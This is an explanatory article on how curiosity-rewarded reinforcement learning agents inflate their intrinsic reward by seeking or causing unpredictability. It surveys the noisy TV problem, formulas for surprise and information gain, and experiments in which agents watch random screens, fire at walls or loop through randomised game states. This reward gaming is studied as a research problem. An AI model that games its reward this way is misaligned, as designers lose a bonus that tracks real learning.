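# How curiosity-rewarded agents inflate their own reward by creating surprise or uncertainty

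## How curiosity rewards are calculated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent observes its environment (a game screen, say, or the joint angles of a robot), takes an action, and receives a new observation together with a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward, and the usual total is the discounted return:

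G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 100 steps later adds about 0.37 to the return.

Task reward is the reward that represents what the designers want done, such as points in a game. It often comes too rarely to learn from. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player moves between rooms and scores only on finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent that begins with random moves almost never completes the long sequence that leads to the first score, and until it does, training has no signal about which moves were better. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the same problem in much simpler tasks. In one, a car earned +1 only on getting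 out of a valley, and an agent that explored by adding random noise to its controls almost never got it out.

Designers can write intermediate rewards by hand, but this takes expert knowledge and easily goes wrong. In a navigation task, Aubret and colleagues point out, a reward for getting closer to the goal requires the shortest path to the goal, which is the very problem the agent has to solve. The other remedy is a bonus that the learning system computes from the agent's own experience. The usual name for it is intrinsic reward, a term that Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, credits to Singh and Barto. In the simplest arrangement the agent trains on

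total reward = task reward + η × bonus

where the weight η sets how strongly exploration competes with the task. Where no task reward exists, the bonus is the whole reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides intrinsic rewards into a knowledge-based kind, for learning about the environment, and a competence-based kind, for mastering skills. Curiosity rewards are the knowledge-based kind.

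### The formulas

Most curiosity rewards need a world model, the agent's learned predictor of what will happen next. Write p(o | h, a) for the probability that the model gives to observation o after history h and action a. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprise = −log₂ p(o | h, a)

An observation the model gave probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one it gave probability 1/1000 carries about 10 bits. When observations are images or sensor readings, designers often replace surprise with prediction error, the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations. Prediction error matches surprise, up to a constant and a scale factor, if the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width. Schmidhuber dates the first reward of this kind to his own 1990 work, while *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) credits a 1991 paper of his. He later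 wrote that the early version "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a predictor improves wherever its error is high.

That assumption can fail because average surprise, or entropy, mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works, and let the agent hold a probability distribution over θ, its beliefs. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, splits the entropy of the next observation accordingly:

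entropy of o = average entropy of o with θ known + expected information gain about θ

The first term is irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which no amount of data removes. The second is reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks as it learns.

Information gain is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones after an observation:

information gain = Σ p(θ | h, a, o) · log₂ [ p(θ | h, a, o) / p(θ | h) ], summed over all θ

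Before the agent sees an observation o, the expected information gain is the mutual information between o and θ, which is how much the agent expects o to reduce the entropy of its beliefs about θ. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) traces this quantity to Lindley's 1956 work on the information in an experiment. According to *Computational Curiosity*, Storck and colleagues turned it into a curiosity reward in 1995. Some authors call information gain "Bayesian surprise".

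The logarithm in the formula matters because a bonus without it can reward an agent more for learning less. Viteri and colleagues compare two ways of learning about four unknown fair bits. One reveals all four at once, and the other reveals only three, one after another. Information gain is 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second. If the bonus were instead the summed absolute change in the probabilities, the totals would be 1.875 and 3, so the agent would earn more from the second way because it changes its beliefs in more steps.

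Learning progress is the fall in the world model's error:

learning progress = error of the earlier model − error of the updated model

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress in 1991, after noting that an agent rewarded for error alone stays wherever noise keeps the error high. He compares an agent sitting in the dark, which soon has no surprise, with one watching a screen of white noise, which has a great deal. Neither agent's predictor can improve, so learning progress is zero for both. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) made the idea practical for neural networks by comparing the current model with a version from k steps earlier. A reward for surprise alone also did well on a wide range of tasks in that paper, which helps explain why designers still use it.

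Count-based novelty needs no predictor:

bonus = β / √N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β is a constant. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits this form to Strehl and Littman (2008). The inverse square root matches the rate at which the error in an average over N samples shrinks. Sutton's Dyna-Q+ (1990) used an earlier bonus that depended on how recently the agent had visited a state. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as the earliest bonus of its kind known to its authors. Plain counting is impractical in large environments. Houthooft and colleagues calculate that a simulated walking robot with 26 state and action dimensions, each divided into only ten bins, would need a table of 10²⁶ counts, nearly all of which would stay at zero. *Unifying Count-Based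 Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) avoids this problem with pseudo-counts, which it infers from how much a probability model's prediction for an observation changes after that observation occurs once more.

### Two coins

If an agent's model treats a coin as fair with complete certainty, every flip carries −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit of surprise, however many flips the agent has seen. Prediction error also stays constant, since with heads coded as 1, tails as 0 and a forecast of 0.5, the squared error is always 0.25. No flip changes the agent's beliefs, so information gain and learning progress are zero.

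Now take a coin whose chance of heads, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The forecast for the first flip is again 1/2 and the surprise is again 1 bit, but this time the flip carries information. If it lands heads, the belief density over θ changes from a flat 1 to 2θ, and the divergence of the new density from the old is

∫₀¹ 2θ · log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits

Tails gives the same figure by symmetry, so 0.28 bits is also the expected information gain. The other 0.72 bits of expected surprise are irreducible. They are the entropy of a coin whose bias the agent knows, averaged over all the biases it might have. On the second flip, the model gives probability 2/3 to the side that came up first, so expected surprise falls to 0.92 bits. Subtracting the same 0.72 bits leaves 0.20 bits of expected information gain. After a hundred flips that split evenly, the next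 one still carries 1 bit of surprise but only about 0.007 bits of expected information gain, which makes the second coin practically equivalent to the first.

| Bonus (expected value) | Fair coin: flips 1, 2, 3 | Unknown coin: flips 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, in bits | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.92, 0.87 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0, 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.20, 0.15 |
| Learning progress, in bits | 0, 0, 0 | 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 |
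| Count bonus, with β = 1 | 1, 0.71, 0.58 | 1, 0.71, 0.58 |

The count bonus is the same for both coins, though it does fade. The learning progress row depends on how one measures the error, and here it shows the fall in expected surprise on a fresh flip. If the system instead rescored the first flip after updating on it, the apparent progress would be log₂(4/3), about 0.42 bits, because the model has just adapted to that flip.

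Some working systems depart from these formulas by rewarding information about a hidden state of the world instead of the rules by which the world works. Belikov warns that an agent gains this kind of information on every throw of a die. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) uses a reward of this form for one of its agents, which learns its own compressed description of what it sees. The bonus is the divergence between the model's description of the new state given the observation and its forecast of that description without the observation. If the description records which side a fair coin landed on, the divergence is 1 bit on every flip, so the bonus is again a measure of surprise.

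A second departure is rescaling the bonus. Houthooft and colleagues compute information gain with a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its own weights, and they divide each gain by a median of recent gains before adding it to the task reward. This keeps the bonus at a usable size, but the bonus may not shrink as learning slows, because a tiny gain is then divided by a similarly tiny median.

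### What counts as gaming

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines reward hacking as convergence to behaviour that maximises the combined reward to the detriment of the real reward. Many curious agents have no task reward to harm, so gaming a curiosity bonus needs a different definition. An agent games its bonus when the bonus rises but the learning it is a proxy for does not. One could test for this by scoring the world model on a fixed set of situations, chosen in advance, before and after a stretch of experience. If the agent has collected a large bonus but the score has not changed, the bonus is no longer tracking learning. This test does not show whether the learning would have helped the agent act better, which is its value of information.

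The two coins are the simplest case, and Viteri and colleagues prove a version of it. In their example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes an irreversible choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display dark, or it can keep the display running and see a stream of random digits and colours whose probabilities it already knows. For every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, every policy that maximises surprise skips the inspection, while every policy that maximises information gain inspects. The proof concerns optimal policies, so the problem comes from the reward, not from poor training. It does not show how often a real learning agent would find such a policy.

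An agent can find an existing source of curiosity bonus or create one, and evidence that agents do one is not evidence that they do the other. Mantiuk and colleagues simulated the first case in grid worlds where patches of slippery ice made the outcome of a move random. An agent rewarded for information gain explored more of the map than the other agents, but it kept risking the ice and slid into fatal lava, because the randomness there took so long to learn. Belikov illustrates the second case with a robot that has a notebook and whose reward depends on how well its actions can be inferred from what it later observes. The robot can maximise that reward by filling the notebook with random symbols. Belikov argues that all information-based rewards have similar failure modes, but the robot is a thought experiment and he reports no test of it.

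Designers can remove a source of surprise that the agent finds, such as a noisy TV in a simulated maze, but they cannot remove one that the agent creates without also taking away the actions it uses to create it. An agent that settles in front of a random display shows only that it seeks out existing surprise. To show that an agent creates surprise, the environment must stay predictable until the agent disturbs it.

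There are four main routes, and the coins can illustrate each of them.

| Route | Example with coins | Bonuses it can raise | Why the bonus misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Keep flipping a coin already known to be fair | Surprise, prediction error | There is nothing to learn |
| Useless detail | Memorise the scratches on every coin in a jar | All four | The learning is real but not worth having |
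| Hide and reveal | Cover a coin, shake it, then look | Surprise, information gain about hidden states | The agent made the ignorance that it removes |
| Forget and relearn | Erase the record of the unknown coin's flips and start again at 0.28 bits | Information gain, learning progress | The agent had the knowledge before |

Learning useless details fits the definition of gaming least well, because it does improve the agent's world model. It counts as gaming only if the designers meant the bonus to reward learning about something in particular, and they seldom write down what that was.

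## Seeking and causing randomness

Random events, such as flips of the fair coin, keep surprising an agent that has nothing left to learn about them. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) identify this as a limitation of curiosity based on prediction error.

If a remote control switches a television to one of 30 channels at random, a perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/30, so every press brings log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of surprise. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) explain in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that the next press is still unpredictable after the agent has seen every show on every channel. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

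### What a constant bonus is worth

If a random source gives a bonus of c at every step, the discounted return from staying with it is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

A bonus that fades with the number of visits n returns much less. Besides the 1/√n of the count bonus, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, mention a faster-fading form from earlier work, 1/n. If all three bonuses start at c, their returns are:

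| Bonus on the n-th visit | Return with γ = 0.99 | Return with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| c (random source) | 100c | 1,000c |
| c/√n | 16.4c | 54.6c |
| c/n | 4.7c | 6.9c |

A place whose bonus shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, would need a starting bonus about six times the television's to be worth as much at γ = 0.99, and about 18 times at γ = 0.999. A longer horizon therefore makes the noisy TV problem worse, but it can also help agents explore. In "Exploration by Random Network Distillation", agents trained on curiosity alone found more rooms of Montezuma's Revenge with γ = 0.999 than with γ = 0.99.

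The table overstates the television's advantage because it assumes that the agent stays in one place. A real agent can leave a place when its bonus fades and collect a fresh bonus somewhere else. Exploring earns more than watching as long as new places bring in more than c per step. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told the news site Quartz that agents did sometimes leave the television, but only when their surroundings seemed more interesting than the next channel. However, a maze has a limited number of new places, while the television can keep supplying a bonus indefinitely.

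A small bonus can outweigh a task reward. Suppose reaching a goal 200 steps away gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 at the start, ignoring any bonus on the way. Watching the television indefinitely is worth 100 times its weighted bonus per step, so it has a higher return than the goal if that bonus is above about 0.0013.

Fading bonuses are also less safe than they appear in the table, because they fade only if observations repeat. An agent that counts how often it has seen each picture soon has high counts for all 30 channels. If the screen shows white noise instead, every frame is new, so each count stays at one and the bonus never falls.

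### Three sources of unpredictability

Some noise is there whatever the agent does, such as static on a screen or, in an example from Quartz, light shimmering off a waterfall. The agent collects the bonus just by looking at it. A 2017 method called ICM introduced a reasonable filter for this kind of noise. It trains a network to infer, from two consecutive frames, which action the agent took between them. It then measures prediction error on the network's internal description of the frames instead of on the pixels. Static that changes regardless of the agent's actions does not help identify the action, so training does not push the network to describe it.

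Other noise appears only when the agent triggers it, as with the remote control. The ICM filter fails here because a change of picture is the best available evidence that the agent pressed the button. The network encodes each frame separately before comparing them, so each encoding has to keep enough of the picture to show that it changed. The random content therefore stays in the encoding, and the agent keeps earning a bonus for it.

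An agent can also cause events that follow exact physical laws but that its model cannot predict for long, for example by knocking over a stack of blocks. Suppose any error in the estimated positions doubles every tenth of a second while the blocks tumble. If the camera measures positions to one part in 1,000, the error grows to the size of the whole scene after about ten doublings, or one second. A camera a thousand times more precise would add only one more second of useful prediction.

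Filters have particular trouble with this kind of event because it isn't random. A method that subtracts irreducible uncertainty should, in principle, subtract nothing here, since a better model with better data would predict the fall. The agent can't distinguish an error it has not yet learned to reduce from one it never will. Burda and colleagues note in the large-scale study that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or an incomplete view of the environment can cause exactly the same problem as true randomness. A bonus for learning progress would fade in such cases, but according to the distillation paper, such bonuses take a lot of computation and are hard to scale.

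Unlike the television, toppled blocks have to be reset before they can produce more surprise. If there are ten blocks and the model can narrow each one's landing place to eight equally likely spots, one fall brings 30 bits of surprise. If the agent needs 60 steps per cycle to rebuild the stack and earns nothing meanwhile, the return at γ = 0.99 is 30 / (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), or about 66 bits. The 30-channel television returns about 490 bits over the same horizon, even though a single press brings only 4.9 bits, so an agent with both available would do better with the television.

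### The television in the maze

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" was the first paper to systematically examine agents that train on curiosity alone. Burda and colleagues ran them in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The bonus was the squared error in predicting the next frame's features, which are a compressed description of the frame. The team concentrated on features from the ICM method and features from a network with fixed random weights. Agents with ICM features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%, although neither received game points as reward during training.

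Some of this success may come from unpredictable displays. In Bowling, a curious agent outscored agents that had trained on a simplified version of the game score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* suggests that this happened because the scoreboard flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. The agent may have learned to bowl strikes because the flashing gave it curiosity reward.

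Burda and colleagues did not see agents get stuck on noise in the games, so they built a simulated maze with nine rooms to test for it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal in any trial, while agents with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

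The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They report that this "drastically slows down learning" for agents with either type of feature, but that some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. In their discussion, they do not quantify the slowdown or say whether ICM or random features recovered better.

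This is good evidence that curious agents will use a source of noise when they have an action dedicated to it, but weaker evidence that they stay stuck on it permanently. The return calculation describes an agent that has already found the best policy, while a learning agent still tries other actions. If it reaches the goal by chance often enough, the task reward can pull the policy away from the screen. The distracted agents that recovered also did better than the agent without curiosity, which never reached the goal.

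### Tests with ammunition, images and white noise

The clearest unplanned case comes from *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018). The agents had to find goals in randomly generated 3D mazes, using a standard set of nine actions that included firing a laser-like gadget, which did not help with the task. In the mazes where goals were hardest to reach, the ICM agent learned to fire at the walls until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap note that the effect of a shot is predictable in theory, but that predicting it seems to take more knowledge of physics than the agent has.

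They also tested the agents with no task reward and measured how much of the maze each one covered. The ICM agent scored 72, while PPO, the standard learning algorithm underneath all their agents, scored 191 without any bonus. PPO had no reward to learn from, so the curious agent explored less than one acting close to randomly. Removing the fire action hardly helped, as ICM then scored 87 against PPO's 217. From videos, the team guessed that the ICM agent stayed near walls with varied textures because a small movement there changes the whole view, which makes the next frame harder to predict.

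In a separate set of experiments, Savinov and colleagues covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. In one version the agent had an action that switched the picture to a random one from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal images. In another the screen showed fresh noise at every step, and in the last the noise changed only when the agent used the special action. These are the average task rewards in the mazes where the agent never started in the same room as the goal:

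| Agent | No TV | 3 images | 10 images | 30 images | Constant noise | Noise on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (PPO) | 8.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| ICM | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Bonus for new map squares | 54.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

Without a television, ICM did somewhat better than no bonus, though results varied a lot between runs. With a television, it did worse in all five versions and lost between 46% and 66% of its reward, which fits the theory. However, not all of the loss comes from curiosity. The agent in the bottom row received a bonus for visiting new squares on the map, based on the simulator's coordinates, so nothing on the screen could affect the bonus. It still lost about a third of its reward, presumably because random pictures make it harder to learn to navigate by sight.

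In an easier version of the maze, this second effect dominates. The agent with no bonus fell from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6, and ICM fell from 23.8 to between 6.9 and 10.5. The ICM numbers alone would make the noisy TV look much more harmful there than it was.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that ICM filters out noise the agent does not control, because ICM did about as badly with constant noise as with noise triggered by the agent's action. The filter may have worked and the damage may have come from the agent's impaired vision, but the agent with no bonus saw the same noise and did better. The team reports rewards but not how often each agent pressed the button, so we can't tell whether the filter worked.

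*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) reports a more demanding test in MiniWorld, a 3D simulator. The agent had to find a red box in a maze, but at any time it could choose a "watch TV" action and see a frame of white noise. One of the agents used random network distillation (RND), in which the bonus is the error of a network that learns to imitate a second, fixed network with random weights. In this test, RND gave its largest bonuses to the noise. OpenAI had described RND as immune to the noisy TV problem because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same frame, but each frame of white noise is a new input.

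Over five runs, PPO with no bonus reached an average task reward of 0.85. The only curious agent to beat it was RND with an added memory, which reduces the bonus for surprises that resemble earlier ones. It reached 0.9, an improvement of about 25% over RND alone, which therefore scored roughly 0.7. PPO did so well without a bonus that curiosity could add little in this maze. The test therefore measures how much a distraction lowers a curious agent's reward, but it gives little evidence about whether curiosity is worth that loss in a maze such as the one in the large-scale study, where agents without curiosity never found the goal.

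### Dying and restarting

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues write that in practice the agent avoids dying, because death returns it to the beginning of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, losing all lives resets the bricks to a familiar pattern, so the agent stays alive to see new ones. Quartz reported instead that the researchers found an agent would sometimes "die on purpose just to see the Game Over screen", but nothing in the paper supports this. CodyWild's ShortScience summary quotes the passage on avoiding death, and The Next Web's *Researchers gave AI curiosity and it played video games all day* (2018) quotes the one on Breakout. Neither repeats the Game Over claim.

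The return calculation shows why dying is usually a bad deal. Let b be the bonus for the Game Over screen. Dying is worthwhile only if

b + γ × (return from the start of the game) > return from playing on

Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 1 per step while it keeps playing, but after a restart gets nothing for the 100 steps it needs to return to where it was. With γ = 0.99, continuing is worth 100 and restarting is worth about 37, so the Game Over screen would have to give about 64 times the ordinary bonus to make up the difference. It might do so the first few times, when the screen is new, and an agent early in training could conceivably seek it out. But the bonus should soon fade because the screen is always the same.

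Reinforcement learning systems normally tell the agent when an episode ends and count no reward after that point, so an agent that dies loses all its future bonus, and any positive bonus teaches it to survive. Burda and colleagues note that a constant reward of 1 for each step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout. They removed the end-of-episode signal for this reason, so their agents' avoidance of death was a real effect of curiosity. That effect depends on the restart being familiar. In a game that generates a new level after every death, dying would itself lead to new observations, and an agent might well learn to die repeatedly. The mazes of Savinov and colleagues had new layouts in every episode, but the episodes had a fixed length, so agents could not restart at will.

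Curious agents can also die without seeking death. Le and colleagues tested four surprise-based bonuses in a grid world where the agent has to cross a field of lava. All four lowered the average score, from 78 with no bonus to between 25 and 56. They suggest that the bonus leads agents into danger because states near the lava are hard to predict. This result resembles the lava deaths that Mantiuk and colleagues saw on slippery ice, but Le and colleagues' scores varied widely between runs and their paper does not report the number of deaths.

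Ignoring the end of an episode when calculating the task return, as well as the curiosity return, can create a different exploit. The distillation paper warns that an agent could find a reward near the start of a game, deliberately get a game over, and repeat this forever. To prevent this, Burda and colleagues let the curiosity return continue across episodes but cut off the task return at each game over. OpenAI later mentioned a bug that had accidentally removed this cut-off, which the team noticed only because the agent's estimates of future task reward looked "suspiciously periodic". One would expect this pattern from an agent that restarts on purpose, although OpenAI does not say that this was happening.

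### Whether agents build their own sources of randomness

In each of the television experiments, the designers supplied the source of randomness and usually a button to operate it. An agent that presses such a button triggers noise but doesn't create its source. The firing agents come closer to creating one, since the walls were predictable until the agent shot at them and nobody had added the gadget as a trap. But the gadget was still part of the environment, and the agent needed only one action to use it.

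Burda and colleagues had a curiosity-driven agent control both paddles in Pong, and the rallies grew longer until the Atari emulator malfunctioned and began to cycle through random background colours. The agent had caused randomness that no designer had built in. The long rallies are enough to explain the malfunction, and there is no sign that the agent kept playing in order to reach the colours. The rallies had been getting longer well before then, and the emulator stopped responding to the agent's actions once the malfunction began.

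In theory, an agent can gain a lot of reward by building a source of randomness. If construction takes k steps with no bonus and the result then gives c per step, the return is γᵏ × c / (1 − γ). For k = 200 this is about 13c at γ = 0.99 and about 820c at γ = 0.999. But this behavior is hard to discover, because a learning agent has to complete the construction by chance, probably many times, before training can reinforce it, and the only reward along the way is whatever novelty the parts offer. The same difficulty keeps agents without a bonus from scoring in Montezuma's Revenge, and it may be the main reason nobody has reported an agent building a source of randomness.

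An experiment could test this directly by putting agents in a room of inert parts that produce noise only when an agent combines several of them. It would need a control agent with no curiosity bonus, to show how often the combination happens by accident, and a range of values for k, to show how long a construction a curious agent can learn.

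## Telling noise from what can be learned

The noisy TV traps agents because prediction error mixes irreducible with reducible uncertainty. Information gain separates them, at least for an agent that can calculate it exactly. Suppose a television shows observation o with probability q(o), and the agent already knows q. Every hypothesis θ that the agent still considers possible then gives o the same probability, so p(o | h, a, θ) = q(o), and Bayes' rule gives

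p(θ | h, a, o) = p(θ | h) · q(o) / Σ p(θ′ | h) · q(o) = p(θ | h)

since q(o) cancels and the beliefs p(θ′ | h) sum to 1. The new beliefs equal the old ones, so every logarithm in the information gain formula is log₂ 1 = 0. The bonus is zero for every single frame, not just on average, however many pixels the screen has.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives another formula that leads to the same result. Expected information gain equals the average divergence of each hypothesis's forecast from the agent's overall forecast. If every hypothesis gives the same forecast for the television, the divergence is zero, and so is the expected information gain, however random the picture is forecast to be.

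In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and seeks only information does not count noise as information. A grid world in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, had a tile next to the starting position that emitted random observations. Two agents that sought entropy stayed to watch the tile, while the agent that sought information gain explored normally.

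If the agent doesn't know the television's probabilities, it earns a bonus while it learns them. For 30 channels with unknown probabilities, the expected information gain from the next press is roughly 21/n bits after n presses, once n is well above 30. After a thousand presses, the expected gain is about 0.02 bits per press, compared with 4.9 bits of surprise.

The bonus can fade much more slowly when there is more to learn. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that information gain goes to zero if the agent's hypotheses include the truth and the noise follows a bell curve of constant width. For one Bayesian model of smooth functions, they derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of data points, d is the number of state and action dimensions, and α measures smoothness. With d = 6 and α = 1 this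 is n^(−1/8), so halving the bonus takes 256 times as much data. They add that an agent that chooses its data well might beat this rate.

Exact calculation requires listing the hypotheses and doing a Bayesian update over all of them, which is only feasible in very small worlds. The methods below are approximations, and noise can affect each one differently.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent for the error a trained network makes when imitating a fixed random network. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing to be predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first is useful for exploration. RND removes the second and third, because the trained network can, in principle, copy the fixed one exactly.

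The fourth remains. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that RND's bonus has no well-defined rate of decline with repeated visits, because the rate depends on how the network trains. With 30 pictures on the television, the trained network has only 30 outputs to learn, but with white noise it has to imitate the fixed network on all possible noise. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) warns that it may never do this well if the noise is varied enough. RND has no model of how actions change the world, so nothing else in its bonus would draw the agent away from the television.

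### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a set of models that start from different random weights and learn from the agent's experience. A common bonus is the variance among their predictions. The predictions differ where data is scarce, but with enough data they should converge on the same average, even when the outcome is random.

Caron and colleagues show that this can be an estimate of information gain. If each model outputs a full probability distribution, the expected gain is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. If five models all give each of 30 channels a probability of 1/30, the expected gain is 4.9 − 4.9 = 0 bits. If two models each give probability 1 to a different outcome, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

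Noise adds to the reward again if the models' estimates do not settle. Suppose each model estimates a pixel's average brightness and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards every new sample. The estimate keeps fluctuating, with a variance of about 5% of the noise's own variance. Models that train on different samples fluctuate independently, so they keep disagreeing by that amount. A smaller step would reduce the disagreement but also slow learning about everything else.

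Ensembles can also fail in the opposite way. Jarrett and colleagues note that the models often converge on the same outputs too early, which removes the bonus for things the agent hasn't learned yet. Large ensembles also take a lot of compute, since each model must be trained separately.

### Bayesian neural networks

VIME comes closest to the exact formula. The network holds a bell curve for each of its weights, and the bonus is the divergence between these curves before and after an update. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018), which uses a similar method on a compressed description of the world, notes that the exact distributions are usually intractable. Houthooft and colleagues therefore treat the weights as independent of one another and approximate the divergence from a single gradient step:

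bonus ≈ ½ · gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the new observation pushes the weights, and H measures how sharply the divergence curves. Random observations push the weights in different directions, and these pushes tend to cancel out over time. But the formula squares them, so each one produces a positive bonus, which shrinks only as the network becomes more certain of its weights.

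VIME's rescaling by the median can then make a small leftover bonus large again. If the typical recent gain is 0.001 bits and the gain from the television is still 0.02, the rescaled bonus is 20 for the television and 1 for a typical step. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the rescaling does no harm because the gains stop varying once the model has learned everything. That is true of a fully trained model, but an agent does most of its exploring earlier. None of the noise experiments below include VIME, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

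### Predicting the mean and the variance

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, take a more direct approach. Their aleatoric mapping agents (AMA) use a network with two outputs, one for the expected next frame and one for the variance of each pixel around it. For each pixel, training minimises

loss = (squared error) / variance + λ · log(variance)

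A high variance makes errors cheaper through the first term but costs more through the second, so the network does best by claiming high variance only where its errors really are large. The bonus is

bonus = squared error − w · variance

For a fair coin coded as 0 and 1, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so the bonus is zero when w = 1. The team used w = 2 in its video game experiments. With that value, the bonus would be −0.25 per flip, which would give the agent a reason to avoid the coin.

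The method works only if the network learns the variance correctly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, and that variance estimates are less reliable on the unfamiliar data a curious agent seeks out. A network can also assign high variance to something predictable but hard to learn, which leaves the agent little incentive to explore it.

The team first tested AMA on pairs of handwritten digits, where it had to predict the second image from the first. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Ordinary prediction error stayed much higher on the random pairs, while AMA came to give both kinds of pair about the same bonus.

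They then tested agents in MiniGrid, a simple grid world with several rooms, where an otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. With this source of noise present, the agent rewarded for prediction error visited far fewer states and RND did poorly, but AMA was almost unaffected and an ensemble also did well.

In Mario and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph, and agents trained on the bonus alone. RND, ICM and the ensemble were all vulnerable. The researchers suggest that RND and ensembles break down when the extra action can produce many new states. In Mario, the ensemble did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs. AMA was the only method that did not fail badly, but RND and ICM both beat it when the extra action was absent, probably because AMA predicts raw pixels.

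AMA also depends on the constant λ, which controls how readily the network treats something as random. In MiniGrid, an agent running an early version of the code with λ = 0.1 found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the television and 5 with it. A designer who did not know about the television would have had little reason to choose 0.1 over 1.

The paper's most interesting result comes from the Atari game Bank Heist, in which the player drives a car through mazes and robs banks. Whenever the car leaves one side of the screen and re-enters, the banks move to random places. An agent trained only on ICM's bonus explored for a while, then repeatedly drove in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. Both the explosions and the banks' new positions were unpredictable. Burda and colleagues had not seen agents get stuck on noise in Atari games,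 so this is an exception. It is useful because the randomness was part of the original game.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured the trap's effect on exploration by counting the pixels the car covered per episode. Adding predicted variance to ICM's own features was enough to avoid the trap. Results for the pixel-based AMA agents varied more. Two of the five runs covered the maze well, two did so extremely well, and one stopped exploring. The agents learned that the police leave a car alone if it robs no banks, which let them explore for very long episodes. Most of the other methods also avoided the trap, but they didn't explore much either.

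### Predicting in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues ask how well a model can explain an outcome after seeing it. Suppose an agent bets that a hidden die will show a six, and loses. It could not have known that it would lose, but it can now infer that the die showed one to five, which made the loss certain. If the agent did not understand the game, knowing the roll would not help it explain the result.

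The method treats each next state as x′ = f(x, a, z), where x is the current state, a is the action and z stands for everything random. One network estimates z from x′. A second network reconstructs x′ from x, a and the estimated z, and the bonus includes its error. When x′ is pure noise, the estimate can contain all the randomness, so the error falls to zero.

This alone would fail, because the first network could copy the whole outcome into z and make every error zero. Jarrett and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any information that z carries about x and a, and include the penalty in the bonus. Ideally, z holds only what could not have been predicted, and the bonus goes to zero as the agent learns. In a trained system, if the penalty is too weak relative to the reconstruction error, z can absorb predictable content and the agent stops seeking out things it could learn. If the network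 that produces z is not yet good enough, some of the noise stays in the reconstruction error.

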